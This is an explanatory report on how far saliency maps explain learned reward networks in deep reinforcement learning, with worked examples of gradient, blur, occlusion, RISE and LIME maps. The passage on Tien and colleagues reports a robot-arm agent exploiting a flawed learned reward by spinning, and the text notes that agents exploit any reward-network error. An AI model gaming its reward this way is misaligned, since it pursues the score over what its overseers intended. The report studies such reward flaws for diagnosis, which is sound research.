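# How far saliency maps can be trusted to explain learned reward networks in deep reinforcement learning

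## What a reward network is and what a saliency map claims about it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, such as the screen of a video game, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour, called its policy, to collect as much reward as possible over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions.

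A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward to train on. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. For driving a car or feeding a patient, nobody has a formula that covers everything people care about, and an agent will neglect whatever the formula leaves out. Reward learning instead fits a network to evidence about what people want and uses its output as the reward. This reward network takes an observation and returns one number. The agent trains to make that number large, so it will exploit any mistake in the network that raises the reward.

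### How a reward network learns

The simplest way to train a reward network requires already having the true reward. Researchers record a competent agent's play and the points it earns, then use ordinary regression to fit the network to those points. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained all the networks in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* this way, on Atari games and small grid worlds. The method is for research, since nobody needs a learned copy of a reward they already have. It lets researchers compare the network's output with the true reward, and it keeps the noise of human judgement out of the labels.

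*Learning on the Job* (Nair, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) used a similar network on a real robot that plugs in connectors. The network learned from camera images labelled as success or failure, then supplied the reward while the robot practised on a connector that was not in the training data.

Where no true reward exists, people can still compare. Someone watches two clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The network scores every frame, the scores add up to a total for each clip, and a formula from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons turns the two totals into a probability that the person prefers clip B:

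P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the totals. If they are 1 and 3, the formula gives B a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the choices people made.

Only each clip's total score enters the formula, and individual frames have no labels. Adding a constant to every frame's score makes no difference when the clips are equally long. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, one network might assign high reward to the moment a brick breaks and another to the thinning of the wall, and both could fit the same choices about equally well. So a saliency map of a preference-trained network may highlight something unexpected even when the network fits its training preferences well.

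Comparisons take human time, and a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and co-workers needed thousands of them while the agent trained. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, started instead from 12 recordings of each game, ranked from worst to best. Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, so for most games the researchers cut them into 6,000 pairs of short clips, and each clip inherited the rank of its recording. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor game can contain a good minute, but there are many labels. Agents trained on rewards learned from these clips beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout the best of three training runs averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero the agent scored zero.

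Atari reward networks take a fairly standard input. Michaud and colleagues convert each screen to grey, shrink it to 84 × 84 pixels and stack the latest four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The input is therefore 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. Brown and colleagues also stack four frames, but first blank out the score and the number of lives. The displayed score correlates with reward in the training data but does not cause it, and a network could learn to respond to the score alone. Their network passes the frames through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and then through a layer of 64 units to a single output.

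Papers write the network as R(s'), R(s, s') or R(s, a, s'), depending on its input, where s is the observation before the action a and s' is the observation after it. The Atari networks of Michaud and colleagues have the form R(s'), so they receive only the four frames.

### Why inspect the network before training an agent on it

The usual test of a reward network is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. If the agent does badly, its behavior doesn't show whether the reward was bad or the agent failed to learn from a good one. Michaud and colleagues give this as a reason to examine the network directly. They also want to find faults before training an agent, and certainly before deploying it.

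They also expect objectives to be simpler than the behaviour that serves them. They illustrate this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in an unfamiliar city cannot predict the driver's next turn but can predict that the car will reach the airport. They offer no measurements to support this expectation. They think human objectives are too complicated to write down by hand, so an objective that is simpler than the policy may still be far from simple.

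A reward network that predicts preferences accurately on unseen data can still reward the wrong behaviour, so it still needs to be inspected. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 preference pairs in each of three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, where an arm must bring its tip to a target, the network agreed with the true preference on 96.6% of unseen pairs. But the agent trained on it folded its arm and spun, succeeding in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning agent and 3.4 for the other, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the agent's training. These networks took joint angles, speeds and distances as input, not images, but the failure does not obviously depend on that, because it arose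 when maximising the learned reward drove the arm into fast spinning that the preference data did not contain.

### The map, and four claims a reader may draw from it

A saliency map is one way to examine a reward network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe the general technique as feature attribution, which gives every input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. When the input is an image, the scores also form an image, which researchers lay over the frame as a heat map. If the input is a stack of four frames, each frame has its own layer of scores.

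Almost all published saliency maps of reward networks are gradient maps or perturbation maps, though other methods exist, such as fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour. A gradient map shows how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Software can compute this in one backward pass through the network. To make a perturbation map, the researcher blurs or covers one patch of the input at a time, runs the network again and records how much the output changes.

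Neither family of methods has a right answer to compare its maps with. Wang and colleagues point out that a single prediction cannot determine a whole list of importance scores, because infinitely many lists would account for it equally well, and that "importance" has no rigorous definition. For the Atari network, a map has 28,224 scores to explain one number. Someone therefore has to state what a map is meant to show before anyone can check it, and readers tend to draw several claims from a single map, such as a map of a Breakout reward network that is bright around the ball.

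- The map depends on what the network learned. This is less obvious than it sounds, because a plain edge detector would also pick out a small bright ball on a black background. Parameter dependence is the name for this property, and researchers test it by replacing the learned weights with random ones and making the map again.
- The bright pixels move the output. Changing the pixels around the ball should change the predicted reward more than changing as many pixels elsewhere. This is fidelity.
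- The human reading of the map is right. "It watches the ball" describes a rule inside the network. The same bright patch could come from a network that responds to a ball close to the wall, or to any small object in that part of the screen. To choose between such readings someone has to change one thing in the frame on purpose and see whether the output changes as the reading predicts, which is a counterfactual test.
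- The finding matters for the agent trained on this reward. Some changes to a reward leave the best policy exactly as it was. Doubling every value is one, and potential shaping, which adds a particular kind of difference term to each step, is another.

A saliency map can look right to a person even when the reward it explains is useless. Brown and colleagues published one for the Hero frame that their reward network scored lowest. It highlights the character, the explosion that kills him and the wall he failed to destroy, which are roughly what a person would expect to matter. Yet the agent trained on this reward scored zero. They attributed the failure to probable poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game, neither of which is shown by a saliency map of one frame.

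The list is also in a sensible order to work through. If a map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, it doesn't support any reading of what the trained one learned, and there is no point in measuring its effect on the agent. The report therefore covers the two ways of making a map next, then parameter dependence, then fidelity. After that it covers human readings, first for Atari agents, where most of the experiments are, and then for reward networks. It ends with the trained agent.

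### Explaining a reward network is not the same as explaining an agent

Most of the evidence on all four claims concerns the agent's own networks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: the agent's policy, a sequence of its interactions with the environment, or a single action. It has no category for explaining the learned reward. Even for agents, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that saliency maps have been used mainly as exploratory tools.

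An agent commonly has a policy network, which gives each possible action a probability, and a value network, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The perturbation method in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) produces a separate map for each network at every time step. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) produces one map for every available action, so a reader can compare, for example, the reasons for moving left with the reasons for moving right.

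A reward network outputs a single number and doesn't choose among actions, so a saliency map can only help explain why that number is high or low. This also affects how the map can be tested. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) scores an explanation of an agent by how often the agent picks the same action when it receives only the highlighted parts of the input. A reward network picks no action, so a tester has to decide what counts as a large change in its output. If the network was trained on preferences, even the zero point of that output is arbitrary.

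Many value networks, like reward networks, return a single number for an observation, but they estimate long-run value rather than immediate reward, so their saliency maps may differ. Lu and colleagues compared the two on Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer earns points for filling holes and for hitting a gopher. They used Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. In a frame where the farmer had just filled a hole, the map for the long-run value of hole-filling highlighted the scoreboard, while the map for the predicted immediate reward highlighted the ground and the farmer's body, though not precisely. They suggest that a long-run estimate combines many future steps into one number and so distorts what caused what. A single frame from one game, judged by eye, is weak evidence for that explanation, but it is a reason not to assume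 that results about value maps apply to reward maps.

Few studies examine reward networks themselves. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert wrote that only Michaud and colleagues had attempted to interpret deep, learned reward functions. This was a slight overstatement, because Brown and colleagues had published perturbation maps of eight Atari reward networks in an appendix a year before Michaud and colleagues, and Tien and colleagues made gradient maps of their robot rewards in 2022. The Gopher maps came out in January 2024. In these papers the maps mostly illustrate an argument about something else. Tien and colleagues followed theirs up by removing suspect features from the input and retraining, but their inputs were lists of numbers rather than images.

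Later work has mostly taken other approaches. Wehner and colleagues explain a reward without using pixels, by showing two courses of action from the same starting point and the reward each receives. *RewardExplainer* (2026) deals with the reward models that score language models' answers, and its explanations describe text. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) replaces the opaque network with program code that a language model writes and a person can read. For reward networks that take images, the 2020 study by Michaud and colleagues still appears to be the only one that focuses on saliency maps and tests what they suggest by altering the inputs.

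## Making a gradient map of a reward network

The method for making gradient maps comes from image classification. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a classifier's score for one class, such as "dog". The paper starts with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Close to any one image, a deep network's score is also roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels.

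A reward network has only one output, so nobody has to choose a class. Michaud and colleagues write the map as

∂R/∂(s, a, s')

The gradient of the predicted reward R contains one derivative for every number in s, a and s'. A pixel's derivative is the rate at which R changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter and everything else stays fixed. It doesn't measure how R responds to large changes, such as the ball disappearing from the screen.

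### From a frame to a picture

The software runs the input forward through the network to get R and stores the value of every unit. Then it works backward from the output with the chain rule, multiplying derivatives layer by layer. Training uses the same computation to calculate how to adjust the weights. For a map, the weights stay fixed and the computation continues down to the pixels.

If the network learned from preferences, the map should use the derivative of the clip's total r, not of the probability P that a person prefers the clip. By the chain rule, the derivative of P is P(1 − P) times the derivative of total r. P(1 − P) is about 0.1 when the two clips' totals are 1 and 3, but about 0.0009 when they are 1 and 8, so a map of P is almost blank where the network is most confident.

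The usual next step is to take the absolute value of each derivative. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that this gave clearer pictures for a classifier of ordinary photographs, possibly because the sign depends on the background. For example, a ball has a positive gradient if it is lighter than the floor and a negative one if it is darker. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white. Atari objects mostly keep their colours, so the sign may be worth keeping there too, because it shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the reward.

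The researcher can then show a separate map for each of the four stacked frames or combine them into one. Simonyan and colleagues combined the derivatives for each pixel's red, green and blue values by taking the largest absolute value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) added the channel scores together in *Not Just A Black Box*. For stacked frames, it matters whether absolute values are taken before or after adding. Suppose a network responds to movement by subtracting a pixel's oldest value from its newest. The two derivatives are then +1 and −1. Adding them gives 0, so the pixel disappears from the map, while taking absolute values first keeps it. Either way, the combined map doesn't show which of the four frames mattered.

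The last step is to set the colour scale. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest, high enough to make the rest of the map look black, so they cap values at the 99th percentile. On an 84 × 84 map, the top 1% is about 70 pixels, which all look equally bright after capping. The ball in Breakout covers only a few pixels, so capping can hide that its gradient is many times larger than the next highest.

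In a video, the researcher can scale each frame by its own maximum or all frames by the maximum of the whole video. Suppose the largest gradient is 2 in one frame and 0.02 in the next. If the frames are scaled separately, both have a pixel at full brightness, and a viewer would think the network was equally sensitive in both. If they are scaled together, the second frame is almost black, which correctly shows the lower sensitivity but hides any pattern within the frame. Separate scaling is better for seeing where in a frame the network is sensitive, and common scaling for seeing when it is sensitive.

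Scaling maps separately can also hide differences between two observations within one input. Michaud and colleagues mapped a grid-world network of the form R(s, s') and found far larger gradients in s' than in s. Scaling the two maps separately would have removed that difference. Many studies scale every map separately. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, for example, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scaled each map to the range −1 to 1 and acknowledged that this could hide peculiarities of some methods.

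### A goal block with zero gradient

A small reward worked by hand shows what "slight change" leaves out. Suppose a goal block can stand in two places, with brightness x1 and x2, each between 0 (black) and 1. The reward network has learned to output 1 when it detects no block and 0 when it detects one:

R = 1 − min(1, 2(x1 + x2))

With the block in the first place, the input is (1, 0), so 2(x1 + x2) = 2, the minimum is 1 and R = 0. Dimming the block slightly, to (0.99, 0), lowers 2(x1 + x2) to 1.98, but the minimum is still 1 and R is still 0. Brightening the second place a little doesn't change R either. Both derivatives are therefore zero and the gradient map is blank, even though the block determines the entire reward. Removing it gives (0, 0), where R = 1.

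The gradient is zero here because the output is saturated. It has already responded to the block as much as it can, so a little more or less of the block has no effect. The derivatives are non-zero only when x1 + x2 is below 0.5, where each equals −2. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a two-input network with the same defect and points out that removing one input at a time can also fail. In the toy example, when there are blocks in both places, removing either one leaves R at 0.

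The toy function, max(0, 1 − 2x1 − 2x2), is a single ReLU, the standard unit in these networks, which passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise. A deep network contains thousands of ReLUs, but the toy doesn't show how much saturation occurs in a real reward network. It resembles a rule that Michaud and colleagues suspected in their grid world, but their network's output fell well below zero when they added many goal blocks, whereas the toy's output flattens out at zero.

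### Gradient times input

The simplest variant multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

score of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ

The 2016 DeepLIFT paper, *Not Just A Black Box*, treats the product of the gradient and the pixel value as an estimate of how the output would change if the pixel were set to zero. Its example maps look much cleaner than plain gradients, but part of that may come from the input image. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a sharp edge in the image will produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none.

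The product does not address saturation in the toy, since 1 × 0 is 0. Shrikumar and colleagues make the same point in their 2017 paper, though Adebayo and colleagues write that the product can address saturation. The product can also jump when R barely changes. The first place scores −0.98 at (0.49, 0) and 0 at (0.51, 0), although R only moves from 0.02 to 0. A black pixel always scores zero, whatever its gradient. In Breakout, a gap in the wall is black, so this method can never highlight the gap, even in a network that rewards gaps.

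### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart, and they plotted one pixel's derivatives changing markedly along such a short path. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times and average the maps:

score = (1/n) × Σ ∂R/∂x evaluated at x + noise, with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

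They suggest noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and about 50 copies, beyond which they saw little change. The noise level is the more sensitive of these two new settings. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution maps change with their settings, compared maps at 20% noise with maps at 10% and 30% on image classifiers and found large differences. For an ordinary classifier, more noise made the maps noisier.

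SmoothGrad was not designed to handle saturation, and it barely helps in the toy example. At (1, 0), 10% noise moves about one copy in 5,000 onto the sloping part of the function. With 20% noise, about one in 26 lands there, so each place gets an average gradient of roughly −0.08. Both places get the same score, though only one holds a block.

Nobody has settled whether the speckle is an artefact. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye on 200 images and conceded that scattered pixels might really be central to the classifier's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls the question uncertain. The question matters more for a reward network than for most classifiers, because an agent may find a way to exploit a reward that depends on scattered pixels, and smoothing would remove evidence of that dependence from the map.

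### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, tackled saturation directly. They choose a baseline image x', which stands for the absence of anything to explain, and move in a straight line from it to the real image. They add up the gradients along the way:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂R/∂xᵢ at x' + α(x − x') dα

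In the toy example, the path runs from a black baseline at (0, 0) to (1, 0). The derivative with respect to the first place is −2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the first place scores the integral, −1. The second place scores 0. With blocks in both places, each scores −0.5.

The scores add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, here 0 − 1 = −1. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and consider it especially useful when people use a network's output as a number, as they do with a reward, and not just to pick a label. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, since software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. The same paper reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of that difference. In the toy example, 20 steps give −0.9, an error of 10%, so it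 needs more.

In the toy example, the flat half of the path adds nothing to the sum, but in real image classifiers the flat stretch is not perfectly flat. Wang and colleagues describe work by Miglani and co-workers in which gradients from that stretch made up a considerable part of the final scores, even though the output hardly changed there.

The bigger difficulty is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an image that carries no signal and has a score near zero. A black image meets both conditions for object classifiers, but in the toy the conditions conflict. The black image contains no block, yet its reward is 1. The all-white image has a reward of 0, and the function is flat from there to (1, 0), so every attribution is 0 and the map is blank. The average training image fails in the same way. If the block stands in each place half the time, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and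 the path from there to (1, 0) is also flat. A preference-trained network's zero point is arbitrary, so "near zero" has no fixed meaning.

Wang and colleagues list other baselines that researchers have tried, including a blurred copy of the image, random pixels, and an average over many baselines. Each has drawbacks. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, so this map also fails to show the gap in the Breakout wall. For a reward network, the sensible baseline is probably a real frame without the event of interest, because the scores then explain a difference the researcher cares about. But to choose that frame, the researcher has to guess the event before seeing the map.

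### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had a different complaint. For a picture of a cat and a dog, some of the sharpest pixel maps looked almost the same whichever animal the researcher asked about. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the units respond to larger features but still keep their positions. Each filter k in that layer produces a small grid of activations Aᵏ. The method averages the gradient over the Z cells of each grid and uses the average as the filter's weight:

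αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂R/∂Aᵏ (summed over the cells)

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM's map is only 14 × 14 for the two classifiers described in its paper, and it is enlarged to fit the image. If an Atari network's last layer had a 7 × 7 grid, each cell would cover a 12 × 12 patch of the screen, far bigger than a ball. The user also has to choose the layer, and on a deep classifier the maps became less specific to the class at earlier layers. An Atari network that takes stacked frames usually mixes them in its first layer, so Grad-CAM gives one map for all four frames, while the pixel methods give one for each.

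Grad-CAM loses its main advantage on a reward network, because there are no classes to tell apart. The max(0, ·) step can also do harm. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they only wanted evidence in favour of a class, and without it their maps located objects less well. But a reward can depend on things that lower it. Take a dim block in the toy, at (0.2, 0), and treat x1 and x2 as the cells of a single filter's grid. The weight is −2, so the weighted activation is −0.4, which the max turns into 0, and the block that reduces the reward vanishes from the map. On a reward network, a researcher should either drop the max or map −R as well.

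Selvaraju and colleagues recover fine detail by multiplying the coarse map by guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, has the same faults as guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation barely changes when they replace a classifier's learned weights with random ones.

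### The same network with its pixels renumbered

Some of these methods depend on how the software happens to encode brightness. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shows this algebraically. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w are its weights and b is a constant called the bias. If we add a fixed image m to every input and change each unit's bias to b − w·m, the unit still computes the same value: w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b. Every later layer therefore receives the same values, so the original and modified networks give the same output for every picture.

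"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compared two handwritten-digit classifiers, one using pixels from 0 to 1 and the other using pixels from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. Plain gradients were identical for the two networks, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros differed. SmoothGrad gave the same result for both networks only when the method it smoothed did.

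In the toy, with a dim block at (0.2, 0), both gradients are −2, and gradient times input scores the two places −0.4 and 0. Subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the bias to match changes the input to (−0.8, −1) and leaves the reward at 0.6, but the scores become 1.6 and 2. The empty place now has a larger score than the block, and the block's score has changed from negative to positive. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros has the same problem, because zero meant black before the shift and now means white.

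A baseline defined as the darkest value in the data still works when a constant is added to every pixel, because the baseline shifts by the same amount. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered image instead. They also added an image calculated to make gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat. The cat appeared in the explanation of a digit, both with gradient times input and with integrated gradients.

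This is more a problem with careless baselines than with integrated gradients. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) notes that the scores stay the same if the baseline shifts together with the input and the model, much as a model's explanation should not depend on whether it reads Celsius or Fahrenheit. A researcher who knows what the encoding means can therefore shift the baseline to match, and the encoding of Atari frames is easy enough to find out.

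Adding a picture of a cat to the input is also less of a problem for an Atari reward network than for the digit classifier, which had fully connected layers. A convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position on the screen, so the bias can cancel a uniform shift in brightness but generally not a picture of a cat. A uniform shift is more realistic, because one programmer may scale pixels from 0 to 1 and another may centre them on zero. Their gradient-times-input maps may then differ even though their networks behave identically.

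### Trying the variants on reward networks

Michaud and colleagues tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Shapley values on their reward networks. They report that all four methods performed poorly in their setting, but they give no measurements.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT in place of the gradient. It compares every unit's value with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network, which handles saturation in a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Shapley values average the effect of adding a pixel over all the orders in which pixels could be added. Each order takes one run of the network per input, or 28,224 runs for an Atari stack, so in practice researchers can only sample a few orders.

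Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are easy to compute. For the function min(x1, x2) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two somewhat subjective. A reward that requires two conditions at once, such as a ball being near the wall and moving towards it, resembles this function.

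The negative report is hard to interpret. Guided Grad-CAM has a known defect, but integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the right answer for the toy at (1, 0). They may have failed on the real networks because of the baseline, the number of steps, noise, or something about learned rewards, and the report is a single sentence that doesn't identify the cause. "Poorly" may also mean only that the maps looked uninformative. The report is a fair reason to start with the plain gradient, which Michaud and colleagues used for their grid worlds, though they preferred blurring for Atari screens. It is weak evidence that the other methods would fail on a different reward network.

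## Making a perturbation map of a reward network

A gradient map shows how a network's output responds to tiny changes in single pixels. To measure a whole object's influence, a researcher can alter the part of the screen that contains it, run the network again and see how much the output changes. Michaud and colleagues did this to their Atari reward networks, using a method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018). That method explains agents, so it needs to be adapted slightly for a reward network.

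### The blur method step by step

The method blurs a grey frame I around one pixel position (i, j) and leaves the rest of the frame unchanged. It uses a mask M(i, j) that gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The weights follow a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on (i, j), with a variance of 25 and so a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the peak weight is 1, the weight is 0.61 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.14 at 10.

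It also needs a copy A of the whole frame, blurred with a Gaussian of σ = 3 pixels. The perturbed frame I' mixes the original and the copy:

I' = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A ⊙ M(i, j)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. I' equals the blurred copy at the centre of the hill and the original far away, with a gradual change in between. If the ball in Pong is at the centre, it becomes a faint smear, and the policy network has less information about where the ball is.

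The researcher then runs the network on I' and scores the position:

S(i, j) = ½‖π(I) − π(I')‖²

π(I) is the list of raw numbers, one per action, that the policy network computes before turning them into probabilities. Suppose three actions get 2, 0 and 1 on the original frame, and 1, 0 and 1.5 on the smudged one. The differences are 1, 0 and −0.5, their squares add up to 1.25, and S is half that, 0.625. Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from the raw numbers than from the probabilities.

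Scoring every pixel is slow, so the centre moves 5 pixels at a time and the software enlarges the resulting grid of scores to the size of the screen. On an 84 × 84 frame, the centres in each direction are at 0, 5, 10, …, 80, which makes 17 × 17 = 289 scores. Every pixel lies within three rows and three columns of some centre, where the weight is at least 0.70. The software interpolates between the centres, so part of the map's smoothness comes from the enlargement and not from the network.

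The width of the hill also limits how precisely the map can locate anything. The weight stays above one half for almost 6 pixels in every direction from the center, so a ball two pixels wide tends to produce a bright spot about 12 pixels across.

### From a list of actions to a single reward

Greydanus and colleagues also mapped the value network, which returns one number. The reward version has the same form:

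S(i, j) = ½(R(I) − R(I'))²

The ½ doesn't change the picture, but the square does. A change of 1 scores a hundred times as much as a change of 0.1, so one strong region can hide weaker ones. The square also removes the sign. The plain difference R(I) − R(I') is positive where the region was raising the reward and negative where it was lowering it. Selvaraju and colleagues drew signed maps of this kind for an image classifier, with blue where covering a region lowered the score for "tiger cat" and red where it raised the score. Adding a constant to R doesn't change the difference, so the arbitrary zero point of a preference-trained network doesn't affect the map.

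The agents in the 2018 paper receive one frame at a time and remember earlier ones, so the method smudges only the newest frame. A reward network that takes four stacked frames at once requires a choice of which frames to smudge. Smudging the same place in all four hides both where an object is and how it is moving. Smudging one frame at a time can separate position from motion, but it takes four times as much computation and produces stacks in which the ball is sharp in three frames and smudged in the other.

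If all four frames are blurred together, a map takes 290 forward passes, including one on the untouched input. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed the blur method on Atari agents using an already old graphics card. Their figures work out to roughly 3 milliseconds per blurred frame, or about a second for all 289. A clip of 1,000 frames would take about a quarter of an hour, which is slow for video but fast enough for inspecting a few dozen frames.

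The brightness of the finished map depends on the display gain. In a notebook with the same title as the paper, Greydanus (2017) set the gain by hand to 200 for the policy's blur map and 100 for the value network's, and to 1 and 15 for the corresponding gradient maps. Gains like these make each map legible, but readers can't compare brightness between maps with different gains.

The method can also be applied to a hidden layer instead of the output, as in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which measures how blurring changes the layer's activations in an agent. On a reward network, such a map would show what information reaches that layer, including information that doesn't affect the reward.

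### Why Greydanus and colleagues preferred blurring to gradients

Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps of agents hard to read. They suggested that this is because a gradient gives the change to the input that would raise the output fastest, and that change may have no physical meaning in the game. Blurring instead applies a kind of change chosen in advance, which makes it less certain where things are. For a slight blur, the difference between the outputs for the original and blurred images is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in the image, so the method still measures a slope, but in a direction the researcher has chosen.

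The approximation fails in the case where perturbation helps most. In the toy reward, R = 1 − min(1, 2(x1 + x2)), the gradient is zero at (1, 0), where there is a single block, yet erasing that block raises R from 0 to 1. A perturbation map shows this effect because it measures R after the block is erased. A weak smudge would not show it, because dimming the block from 1 to 0.6 leaves R at 0.

Greydanus and colleagues hypothesize that a fixed direction helps, and they compared the two kinds of map by eye. Stronger evidence for their maps comes from an experiment in which the maps picked out hint pixels they had planted in the frames. However, Huber and colleagues later found that the blur maps depended only weakly on the output layer's learned weights. Both results are for agents, not reward networks.

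### Covering, random masks and fitted models

The oldest perturbation method covers a square instead of blurring it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded a classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the most probable label changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face but not the ball. For a reward network the score is

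S = R(I) − R(I'), where I' is the frame with one n × n square set to a constant

Every pixel in the square gets this score, and the researcher can average the scores where squares overlap. Huber and colleagues write the score as 1 minus the output on the covered frame, which gives the same map after rescaling.

RISE hides many regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by N random masks and average the masks, each weighted by the output it produced:

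S(λ) = (1 / (N × p)) × Σₖ R(I ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(λ)

Here λ is a pixel, Mₖ(λ) is its value in mask k, and p is the probability that a mask keeps a cell. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains that, apart from the smoothing of the masks, a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it. To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues set each cell of a 7 × 7 grid to zero or one with equal probability, smoothly enlarge the grid to slightly more than the image size, and crop it at a random offset. They use a coarse grid because hiding pixels independently can change a classifier's output sharply for no good reason, and because a finer grid needs more samples. They used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another.

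Adding a constant c to the reward R raises every pixel's score by c on average. With a finite number of masks, it also adds speckle, because some pixels are kept more often than others by chance. With 4,000 masks and p = 0.5, a constant of 10 can add speckle with a standard deviation of about 0.16, which would be visible if the real effects were that small. Subtracting R(I) from every output before averaging removes the speckle caused by the constant.

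LIME fits a simple model to the perturbed outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and grey out random combinations of them. They then choose weights w to minimise

Σ exp(−D(I, z)² / σ²) × (R(z) − w·z')²

where z is a perturbed image, z' is a list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels remain, and D is the distance between z and the original. Images close to the original therefore count for more. Only K superpixels may have a non-zero weight, and K was 10 for photographs.

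All pixels in a superpixel share one score, so if a superpixel contains both the ball and some background, LIME cannot highlight the ball alone. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the division into superpixels crucial for this reason. Patches also cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro", and a reward network that responded to the screen's overall brightness would be just as hard to explain with patches. Michaud and colleagues mention one earlier use of LIME on rewards, in which Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted decision trees to a reward function and used LIME to find the features that mattered in individual states.

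Huber and colleagues searched thousands of settings for perturbation methods on Atari value networks, which return one value per action. They kept the settings that did best on an insertion test while taking at most three seconds per map. These settings are a reasonable starting point for a reward network with the same kind of input.

| Method | Settings kept for Atari | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|
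| Covering | Black squares, 2 × 2 pixels | 2.8 |
| Blurring | Circles of radius 3 | 2.6 |
| RISE | 1,000 masks from an 8 × 8 grid, p = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| LIME | 1,000 to 2,000 samples, depending on how the frame is divided | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| SARFA | Black circles of radius 2 | 3.0 |

### Why SARFA has no counterpart for a reward network

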